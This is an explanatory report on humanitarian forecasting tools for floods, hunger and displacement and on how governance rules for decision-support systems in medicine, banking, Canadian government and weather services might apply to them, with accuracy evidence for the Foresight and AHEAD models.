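# Should forecasting tools in humanitarian operations be evaluated and governed like other decision-support systems?

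## What are humanitarian forecasting tools, and what do agencies decide with them?

Humanitarian forecasting tools are the models and expert procedures that aid agencies use to estimate where and when floods, drought, hunger, displacement or armed violence will occur, and how many people they will affect. A forecast here means a statement about a given place and a future period. For example, a forecast might be that a district of Somalia will face a food emergency from June to September, or that a province of Burkina Faso will have 5,000 more displaced people in four months. UN agencies, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, governments and charities use forecasts to set the size of their annual plans, release money, and choose which places and people to help.

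These tools are decision-support systems, meaning their output informs a decision for which a person or institution remains responsible. Medicine, banking and public administration have formal tests and oversight for such tools. How far the same rules would suit humanitarian forecasting depends on how the tools work and how consequential their output is, both of which vary considerably.

Agencies have forecast famines since the 1980s, but forecasts have mattered more since the rise of anticipatory action, which is aid given before a forecast crisis strikes or peaks, usually with money and plans agreed in advance. Agencies organise anticipatory action through frameworks. The Anticipation Hub, a knowledge platform that collects data from aid organisations, defines a framework in its *Table A2. Active frameworks in 2025* (2025) as an arrangement that settles the triggers, actions, financing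 and decision-making process before any warning arrives. A trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, that releases money or starts agreed activities when a forecast crosses it.

Some frameworks have two triggers. A readiness trigger puts staff on standby, and an action trigger starts the measures. According to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) began to move 280 tonnes of stored food to eastern Cuba as Hurricane Melissa neared the island in October 2025. By then, the warning data had reached the readiness trigger and were approaching the action trigger. The food reached close to 182,000 people.

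Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A false alarm is a forecast of a crisis that does not occur, and a miss is a crisis that occurs without a forecast. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### Forecasts from models

Anticipatory action began with weather because weather forecasts were the reliable ones. Traditional weather forecasts come from physical simulations of the atmosphere. Some newer hazard tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes one from Bangladesh. Its developers used historical rainfall records and floodplain maps to train a model to detect when current rainfall began to resemble the conditions that preceded earlier floods. The model flags districts where the risk looks high for the season, but it does not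 predict how deep the water will be. Utkar writes for Omdena, the tool's supplier, but acknowledges that rainfall stations covered the country unevenly and that the model's confidence fell when the weather departed from past patterns.

Displacement is harder to forecast. The best-documented tools for it come from the Danish Refugee Council, and Kjærum and Madsen (2025) describe two of them in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*. One, Foresight, forecasts the number of displaced people in a whole country one to three years ahead. It uses more than 140 indicators from open sources and averages the results of several models. Some of these models are linear equations, and others are gradient-boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

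The other tool, AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement), forecasts the number of internally displaced people in each province or district three to four months ahead. In the model, this number changes from month to month according to conditions such as conflict, food security, climate and development. The model includes conditions in neighbouring areas because most people who flee within their country do not go far. Displacement records are patchy, so the model also estimates figures for the missing months. Many records repeat the previous figure exactly, probably because nobody counted again, and the model accounts for these repeats separately. The developers assume that the link between conditions and displacement is the same in every area and every year. This allows the model to be fitted to limited data, but the assumption is weak where the nature of a war changes.

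The Danish Refugee Council tested AHEAD with hindcasts, in which the tester gives the model only the data from before a chosen past date and compares its forecast with what then happened. The team did this at seven dates for each of 45 provinces in Burkina Faso, producing 315 forecasts. It then compared the results with two baseline forecasts, simple rules that a tool must beat to show it adds anything. One rule predicted no change in displacement, and the other predicted that displacement would keep changing at the average rate of the previous 24 months. AHEAD's average error was smaller than either rule's.

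Exercises like this are a form of validation, which means testing whether a tool performs well enough for how it is used. A result that is good enough for an annual plan may therefore be too weak for deciding where to send cash next month. Assurance also requires evidence, ideally checked independently, that a system meets a stated standard. Kjærum and Madsen both work for the organisation that built AHEAD, so their hindcasts are a developer's validation of its own tool.

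Conflict can also be forecast with simple correlation, without machine learning. In the Sahel, Project 21 collects interviews about protection, the humanitarian work of keeping people safe from violence, coercion and deprivation and securing their rights. In 2022 its monitors held almost 15,000 interviews in 2,500 localities. The Danish Refugee Council grouped interviews by area and week, kept the 246 groups with at least 30 interviews from the preceding four weeks, and looked for answers that correlated with later violence. Fear of moving around on the edge of a town or village was a particularly good sign. People who walk to their fields, or to fetch water and firewood, are often the first to run into armed groups. Kjærum and Madsen propose combining such signs with AHEAD's predictions before an agency acts, partly because they consider it unwise to base decisions on an opaque model, and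 partly to give the communities concerned a say.

### Forecasts from analysts

For hunger, agencies rely mainly on two groups of human analysts, who use the same five-level scale. The scale belongs to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that began in Somalia in 2004. Each level is called an IPC phase.

| IPC phase | What it means for households in the area |
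|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | They can meet their essential food and other needs |
| 2 Stressed | They have just enough food but cannot afford some other needs |
| 3 Crisis | They have gaps in their food consumption, high acute malnutrition, or both |
| 4 Emergency | They have large food gaps, with very high acute malnutrition and excess deaths |
| 5 Famine | They have extreme food gaps, with starvation and very high mortality |

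Famine, the top phase, has the strictest definition. Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), analysts may classify an area in Famine only if they have reliable evidence that more than 20% of households face extreme food gaps, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. A separate review must confirm the finding. If the evidence points to famine but is not reliable for all three criteria, analysts can use the label "Famine Likely".

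In each country, a technical working group of officials, UN staff and charities carries out the IPC analysis, hosted by the government where feasible. The group gathers the available evidence (household surveys, malnutrition measurements, market prices, climate data, interviews), scores its reliability and compares it with a reference table. It then discusses the evidence until it agrees on a phase for each area. Next, the members project the phase for the coming season, up to about six months ahead, based on what they expect to change. Afterwards they assess their own analysis and, if necessary, ask for an outside quality review. According to the manual, results are more likely to be accepted and acted on when many organisations have agreed on them, but consensus takes a long time and groups sometimes fail to reach it.

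The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa, uses the same scale but a different procedure, in which its own analysts make the classification. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* lays out eight steps, which the analysts repeat every four months for the eight months ahead. They set the limits of the scenario, classify present conditions, and write down their assumptions about, for example, future rainfall, prices or fighting. From those assumptions they work out what poor households will earn and what food those households will be able to get, and they classify first the households and then the area. Finally, they list events that could plausibly overturn the scenario.

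The published map shows the most likely outcome for two periods, four and eight months out. FEWS NET's *Monitoring & forecasting acute food insecurity for over 40 years* calls these classifications "IPC-compatible", meaning they follow the IPC's methods but do not necessarily reflect the consensus of food security organisations in the country. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, a 2026 study by Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, compared FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia. It found that their assessments of current conditions largely matched but their projections diverged, so an agency cannot simply swap one for the other in a trigger.

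People, rather than machine-learning models, decide the classification in both FEWS NET and the IPC. FEWS NET's analysts weigh satellite data, price models and harvest forecasts, then choose the phase. Researchers have built machine-learning models that predict IPC phases up to 12 months ahead, but Seyffer and colleagues note that humanitarian operations still rely primarily on FEWS NET and the IPC. Foresight, AHEAD and the Bangladesh flood model do use machine learning, so a rule written only for artificial intelligence would cover them but leave out the two sources of hunger forecasts that agencies depend on most.

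### What agencies decide with a forecast

Agencies use forecasting tools for general awareness, setting annual planning figures, releasing money, choosing districts and choosing households. These uses are ordered from least to most direct in their effect on a particular person, rather than by how many people they affect. An annual planning figure may slightly affect millions of people, while a household list determines whether a few hundred families receive aid.

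The mildest use is general awareness. Staff look at a map or dashboard and start talking earlier than they otherwise would. In Bangladesh, Utkar reports, the flood model sometimes brought coordination discussions forward by several days. No money depended on the model's output, but the earlier discussions gave teams time to review their contingency plans and consider moving supplies.

Annual planning figures matter more, because agencies use them to set the size of their programmes and appeals. Each year the organisations working in a crisis draw up a joint humanitarian response plan, which often includes an expected number of displaced people. Kjærum and Madsen found no consistent practice for producing that number, with some countries using a scenario and others a general expectation of how things will go. They built Foresight to produce these figures. WFP has been testing AHEAD in the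 Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan, and now uses AHEAD's displacement forecasts in programme planning. IPC projections similarly inform early relief and contingency planning for food aid, according to *Integrated Phase Classification*, a handbook chapter from the Food Security Cluster, which coordinates food aid among agencies.

Agencies can decide in advance to release money when a forecast crosses a set threshold. In June 2020, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, released anticipatory funds in Somalia after projected food insecurity crossed such a threshold, while the country faced COVID-19, desert locusts and floods. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) holds much of the money for these schemes. By mid-November 2025, it had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries, covering an estimated 5.6 million people (CERF, 2025).

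If a forecast has enough geographical detail, an agency can use it to choose which districts to prioritise. If AHEAD predicts a surge in one province and calm in the next, the agency can send its staff and stocks to the first. If the forecast has missed a surge in the second province, the people there bear the consequences.

A forecast can determine whether a particular family receives cash. Labeille and Kirby (2026), in *The Price of Preparedness*, describe an International Rescue Committee project in Turkana, Kenya. Over six months, an eight-person team registered 1,300 households and monitored government forecasts. Each household would be paid if a drought or flood indicator reached a threshold. It never did, so no household was paid, although the preparations had cost about $112,000. Staff had already chosen the households, so the forecast determined only whether they were paid.

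### From rainfall to aid in Somalia

In 2024, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved a drought protocol for Somalia that links several of these uses. The Red Cross acts only when both of the protocol's conditions are met.

The first condition uses a forecast of the twelve-month Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI-12), which measures how far a year's rainfall is from the normal amount for that place. Zero is a normal year, and −1 is one standard deviation drier than normal. The index measures only rainfall, and a severe deficit may do little harm where few people live or where herders have had good years, so the protocol adds a condition about hunger.

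The hunger condition starts from FEWS NET's projections, in which analysts follow their eight steps to assign a future phase to each area. The Red Cross converts these phases into a single index weighted by population and compares the index with its own threshold. The process therefore includes both a rainfall calculation, which a computer can repeat exactly, and a projection that depends on analysts' assumptions about prices, harvests and fighting.

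Both conditions were met within months of the protocol's approval. According to the Anticipation Hub's *The Somali Red Crescent Society activates its Early Action Protocol for Drought*, the Somali Red Crescent announced on 28 January 2025 that the forecasts had crossed the thresholds for a severe drought in the Bari, Mudug, Sool and Togdheer regions. The IFRC's emergency fund released 373,102 Swiss francs, about $410,000. The Somali Red Crescent then set out to support the people it judged most at risk in those regions. The forecasts had determined when the money was released, how much was released and which regions it was for, but local staff still had to find the households.

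The arrangement also depends on FEWS NET staying in operation, because half of the Somali trigger requires its projections. Cuts to US aid took the network offline for a time in 2025. In August 2026, *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, 2026) reported that the network had stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen and was promising to resume in September.

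### How much aid now depends on forecasts

Anticipatory action is still a small part of humanitarian aid, but it is growing fast. The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 262 active frameworks in 2025, up from 154 the year before. Agencies activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries, released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people. In 2022, the Hub counted about 70 frameworks and 3.6 million people reached.

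The Anticipation Hub counted 121 activations in 2024, which released $110.7 million. The amount released rose by about 8% that year, while the number of frameworks rose by 70%. The money released was only part of the $248 million committed under the 2024 frameworks, which was enough, by their own plans, to cover 13.1 million people.

These totals need careful reading, partly because the organisations that run the schemes supply the data. The Anticipation Hub's *Notes on the data in Tables A1, A2 and A3* explain that "people reached" includes people who received only an early warning, whom some agencies would not count as beneficiaries. The 262 frameworks were each active at some point in 2025, but not necessarily at the same time. Funding figures also depend on the definition used. The Hub lists $51.38 million in WFP funds available for anticipatory action that year, while WFP's *Anticipatory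 Action Year in Focus 2025* gives $89 million in pre-arranged financing.

Most frameworks deal with floods, droughts and tropical storms. Kjærum and Madsen point out that the Hub's 2023 overview contained only one active framework for population movement. Displacement models have therefore mostly influenced planning, while weather and hunger forecasts already trigger the release of money. The main exceptions are displacement pilots in South Sudan and Burkina Faso.

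Larger sums may follow from a joint platform for disaster risk financing, which six UN agencies launched on 12 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. According to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* (2026), the agencies aim to secure access to more than $3 billion and to protect 75 million people by 2030. They plan to do this in part by tying ready funds to predictive analysis so that governments and agencies can act on early warnings.

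## How are decision-support systems governed in other fields?

No single set of rules covers decision-support systems, so holding humanitarian forecasts to the same standard as "other decision-support systems" could mean several things. US medical regulators, US bank supervisors, the Canadian government and the world's weather services all have their own rules. They disagree about which tools need oversight and what it should involve. The medical, banking and Canadian rules have all changed since mid-2025.

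### Medicine

US law generally treats software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records, test results or clinical guidelines.
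- It supports the judgment of a health professional, rather than advising patients directly.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Critics complained that the 2022 version added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new products, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January.

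Under the current text, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, whether the FDA enforces its device rules depends largely on how quickly someone must decide. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. A professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the program's reasoning. Urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, so people may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them.

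Exempt software still needs documentation. The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for. They should also describe the data and method in plain language and report the validation results, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also show the user when information about a patient is missing. A maker may satisfy the law in another way.

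If the software counts as a device, its maker normally has to produce evidence that it works, and for many products the FDA reviews that evidence before sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness can require a new review. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Patients have no way to contest a recommendation under the guidance, so a patient who is harmed has to complain to the hospital or go to court.

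### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why validation by outsiders matters. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, developed a model that scans those records and warns staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals and health systems adopted it.

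In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 to see how well the model's scores predicted which patients developed sepsis. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point comes too late to help.

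The researchers measured the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At an alert threshold of six, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

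An accuracy figure can be correct under the developer's definitions and still mislead the people who use the tool. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects to its definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

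*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in later tests of the model's first version. Some of the variation came from differences between hospitals. The model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and people with several illnesses, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Researchers at Northwell Health later reviewed 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget.

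Epic has since produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many alerts for patients who did not have sepsis. The study recommended that each institution validate the model locally.

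A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a tool detects 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 950. Of its 135 alerts, 95 would be false. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of famine or sudden displacement.

### Banking

US banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and detect money laundering. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks manage these models. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

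The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the supervisors plan to request information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

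Banks should scrutinize a model according to its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. A model for a large loan portfolio needs more scrutiny than one for a minor internal task. Banks should also assess their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. Likewise, if several aid agencies base triggers on FEWS NET's projections, one interruption in those projections can affect them all.

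Banks should normally validate a model before using it. Validation includes checking the design and assumptions, and comparing the output with what happened. The people who challenge the model can be the bank's own staff, but they need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. A bank should also validate any model it buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

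Two provisions are especially relevant to humanitarian work. If a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the supervisors recommend testing that judgment by comparing the model's results with outcomes. An agency could do the same with IPC and FEWS NET projections without first turning them into machine-learning models. The supervisors also accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it. In that case, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

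Monitoring continues after a model's launch. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider analysing that purpose separately. Banks commonly inventory and document their models. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

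The guidance is meant to protect banks from bad decisions, so it gives customers no right of appeal. Other US laws offer borrowers some protection by requiring lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

### Government decisions in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, but it also covers systems that don't use AI. The government revised the directive in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a way to meet Canadian AI rules.

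According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a department uses a system in live operation to make, or help make, an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers systems that only give a score or summary to an official who makes the final decision. It does not cover systems that carry out calculations or apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Systems that support policy decisions are also excluded, although the government suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for those.

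Before launching a system, a Canadian government department must complete an impact assessment. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final percentage determines which of four levels the system falls into, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV).

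The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but with enough mitigation its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the true one. A system can therefore look safer when less is known about it. This would be a serious flaw in a humanitarian version because agencies often lack data on the people their tools affect.

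Outside experts must review any system at Level II or above, and the department must publish their report or a summary before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two independent reports at Level IV. Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. They check the assessment and supporting documents, but do not necessarily rerun the model. Such a review could have missed the problem in the Epic case, which researchers found by testing the model on their own patients.

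The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to test for bias, monitor results and document decisions. A department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to inspect and test it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Departments must also update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

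Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to give people affected by a decision access to any available means of challenging it. For riskier systems, departments must also give a plain explanation to anyone they refuse a benefit or service. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record complaints and cases where staff overrode a system, and use those records to correct problems.

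Publishing information about a system does not by itself help anyone challenge it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in the federal AI Register, a separate public list that the government launched in November 2025. In their view, the register offers "visibility without contestability". They found that it described the technology but contained little about staff discretion, training or how officials handled uncertainty.

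### Weather forecasting

Weather services routinely verify their forecasts, which means comparing them with what happened. The test for which forecasts this covers is simple, because a service can verify any forecast of something it later observes.

An early dispute showed why the choice of measure matters. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that more than 96% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time. Finley had made 2,803 forecasts, with these results:

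| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's high score came mostly from the 2,680 cases in which he correctly forecast no tornado. He detected 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. His forecasts still contained useful information, unlike the rule of always forecasting "no tornado". Forecasters now usually report detections and false alarms separately for rare events and compare their results with a baseline forecast.

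The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, sets common procedures for scoring global weather models, so that forecasting centres can compare results. In the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors each year and compares them with the errors of a simple baseline forecast built from past storms and the current storm's motion. Weather services largely score their own forecasts, but common procedures and shared observations make it easier for outsiders to check the results. Before replacing a model, a service typically runs the new version alongside the old one.

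Weather forecasting has a good system for measuring errors, but people who suffer losses after a bad forecast have little recourse. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), families of fishermen who died in a storm argued that the government had failed to repair a weather buoy. A US appeals court overturned their award of damages because the law shields the government from liability for this kind of discretionary decision.

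### Common requirements

Eight requirements recur across the four fields, but no field imposes all of them equally. In the table, "device" means FDA-regulated software, and "redress" means a way for an affected person to challenge a decision or obtain a remedy.

| Requirement | US medical software | US banks | Canadian government | Weather services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes: use, users and patients | Yes | Yes, in the impact assessment | Yes: what, where and when |
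| Independent validation | FDA review for many devices; none for exempt software | Yes, though bank staff may do it | Expert review from Level II | Partly: own scoring under common procedures |
| Performance by subgroup | Recommended, by patient group | Not specified | Bias testing | By region and lead time, rarely by social group |
| Change control | New review for significant device changes | Further analysis for new uses | Updated impact assessment | Old and new versions run together |
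| Monitoring | Reports of serious harm from devices | Yes | Yes | Yes, continuously |
| Override | Exemption depends on professional judgment | Banks may adjust model output | Human final decision at Levels III and IV | Forecasters may depart from the model |
| Records | Description of data, method and testing | Documentation and model inventory | Published assessment and decision records | Archive of forecasts and observations |
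| Redress | None in the guidance | None in the guidance | Yes | Very limited |

Of these rules, only the Canadian directive includes redress for people affected by the tool. Elsewhere, they must rely on other laws, if any apply. The directive is also mandatory for the departments it covers, whereas the bank guidance is unenforceable and the FDA's guidance mostly consists of recommendations for meeting binding law. A humanitarian agency could therefore adopt the banking standard and still have no obligation to anyone outside the agency.

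### Three humanitarian uses

These regimes do not generally bind aid agencies, but their tests for which systems they cover can be applied by analogy to cases such as a national planning figure for displacement, an automatic payment made when a drought forecast crosses a set threshold, and a score that determines whether a household qualifies for aid.

| Coverage test | National planning figure | Automatic drought payment | Household eligibility score |
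|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: can a professional check the advice and decide otherwise? | Probably exempt, if planners can see the reasoning | In scope, because payment follows without review | Depends on whether staff can really check the score |
| Banking: does a theory-based method produce an estimate, and how much depends on it? | In scope, with high materiality | Forecast in scope; payment rule alone out of scope | In scope if statistics set the weights; a simple points tally is out |
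| Canada: does the system help decide something about a particular person? | Out of scope | Probably in scope if it determines payment to named households | In scope |
| Weather: can someone compare the forecast with what happened? | In scope | In scope | Out of scope, unless it predicts a measurable outcome |

The banking and Canadian approaches differ most clearly over the planning figure. The banking test would require thorough validation of a model such as Foresight because an entire country's aid plan may depend on its output, while the Canadian test would not cover the model because it makes no decision about a particular person. The medical test would probably exempt it too, since planners have months to examine a figure and can choose another. That exemption would be hard to justify if planners received only the number, without information about the data or the model's past errors.

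For the drought payment, the result depends on which part of the process counts as the tool. A rainfall forecast applies statistical or physical theory, but "pay if the index falls below the threshold" is a fixed rule. A bank would validate the forecast but might leave the rule out of its model inventory, even though a badly chosen threshold can turn a good forecast into a bad decision. Canada's test would probably cover the Turkana cash project, because people had used judgment to design the rule and it determined whether particular families were paid. The answer is less clear for the Somali protocol, which released money to an organisation whose staff then had to find the households.

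The household score comes closest to the decisions that Canada's directive is meant to govern. The scope guide lists generating a score about a client as a covered activity. It also extends protection to non-Canadians abroad, so a federal department that used such a score to select aid recipients could not avoid the directive just because they lived in another country. The directive would cover even a score that staff calculate by adding up points for family size, housing and disability, which the banking test may exclude as simple arithmetic. The department would then have to tell a rejected household how to challenge the decision.

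## How accurate are displacement forecasts?

The banking and weather-service tests would both apply to a national planning figure for displacement, and both require someone to compare forecasts with what happened. The Danish Refugee Council has published such comparisons for its two models, Foresight and AHEAD. On average, each model's forecasts were closer to the recorded numbers than those of the methods its developers compared it with. Both models are least accurate when displacement rises suddenly, which is when agencies most need a warning.

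### Foresight

*An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes Foresight as ŷₕ = fₕ(x), where x is a country's list of indicators, h is the number of years ahead, from zero to three, and ŷₕ is the forecast number of displaced people for that year. The developers fit a separate function fₕ for each h. Many indicators are published late, so the developers first forecast their values up to the current year from past values and include these forecasts in x.

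The 2023 version relied on boosted trees for its central forecast, while the later one averages forecasts from trees and linear equations. The two tend to err in different ways. Trees predict by averaging past cases, so they generally cannot forecast a number far beyond any in the records, whereas a linear equation can extend a trend.

Kjærum and Madsen tested Foresight with 214 hindcasts in 26 countries. They measured each error as the percentage gap between the forecast and the official figure. The median error was 11%, but a minority of forecasts with very large errors raised the mean to 19%. In a country with two million displaced people, those errors would be 220,000 and 380,000 people. About 60% of the forecasts were too low.

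The figures that people produce for humanitarian response plans are also often too low. Kjærum and Madsen examined 140 plans and found that the expected number of displaced people was off by 22% on average, and too low in about 70% of the plans. For 123 of the plans they also had a Foresight forecast:

| | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Response plans | 23% | 17% |
| Foresight | 19% | 12% |

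Foresight's mean error was about a sixth smaller than that of the plans. This is a useful improvement for an agency that now relies on the plans, but they are a weak standard, partly because agencies seldom check the plans' figures afterwards. In an earlier comparison of 20 countries, Nair and colleagues found that only 13 had a numerical estimate in their plans. Foresight was closer than the plan in nine of those 13.

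A harder test would be to compare forecasts with the rule that next year's number will equal this year's. Nair and colleagues tried this rule while choosing their model and found it very competitive in several countries with long-running crises, such as Afghanistan. Displacement in these countries changes slowly compared with the number already displaced, so repeating the last figure gives a small error. Kjærum and Madsen compare Foresight with the response plans but give no error for the "no change" rule. Their results therefore show that Foresight improves on current planning practice, but not how it compares with repeating the last figure.

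A model with a low average error can also miss the crises that matter most. In a pilot test on past data, Foresight's average error for Myanmar was 8.1% one year ahead and 20% three years ahead. Yet Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the model would have missed the Rohingya crisis of 2017, when close to a million people fled the country. Human planners missed it too, according to an evaluation cited by Kjærum and Madsen. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had rated Bangladesh at medium risk of an emergency three weeks before the mass arrivals began. It had little emergency stock there and a small team looking after 34,000 registered refugees.

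Foresight also shows a range around each forecast. In the 2023 version, the range covered the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the true number should fall inside it about half the time. Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether it did. A planner who saw a narrow range therefore had no evidence that the forecast was especially reliable. An outside review of the model, organised by the UN's humanitarian office, used performance figures from only two countries.

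Hindcasts may also overstate a model's accuracy, because the data for a past year have often been corrected by the time someone runs the test. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. According to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement*, the Danish Refugee Council used Foresight to forecast 4.2 million more displaced people in 2025. Instead, the world total fell by 5.4 million to 117.8 million as more people returned home, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Number of forcibly displaced people dips to 118 million*.

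Adding the forecast increase to the previous year's total gives 127.4 million, which is 8% too high. The total fell that year, and a forecast of no change would have been less than 5% too high. When the number of people already displaced is very large, a percentage error can look small even if the forecast gets the direction wrong. The comparison is rough because the world total includes countries that Foresight does not cover. The 8% also cannot be compared with the 19% from the hindcasts, because errors for individual countries can cancel out in a total.

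### AHEAD

AHEAD is a Bayesian state-space model. The "state" is the number of displaced people in an area in a given month, and an official count provides information about it. For a month without a count, the model estimates the number together with the other unknowns, such as how strongly fighting increases displacement. "Bayesian" means that the model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses data to narrow that range.

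Standard time-series methods are designed for records at regular intervals. To handle repeated figures, the developers added a "hurdle", in which the model first estimates whether the recorded number will change, and then by how much.

Across the 315 hindcasts in Burkina Faso, AHEAD's mean error was 15%, about 29% lower than the 21% for both baseline forecasts. AHEAD also had little bias, with 52% of its forecasts too low.

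This is better evidence than the comparison between Foresight and the response plans, because it shows that AHEAD adds something to the latest figure. But the 315 hindcasts come from seven dates in one country, and a single offensive can drive people out of several provinces at once, so they don't amount to 315 independent tests. The result is also weak evidence of how well AHEAD would work in Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the wars and the records are different. The AHEAD programme runs until December 2027, and its teams are still refining the model's accuracy and reach, according to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*.

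AHEAD's errors grew with the size of the change it forecast. The mean error was 21% in the quarter of cases with the largest increases in headcount (more than 4,759 people over three months) and 34% in the quarter of cases with the fastest relative growth (more than 35.4%).

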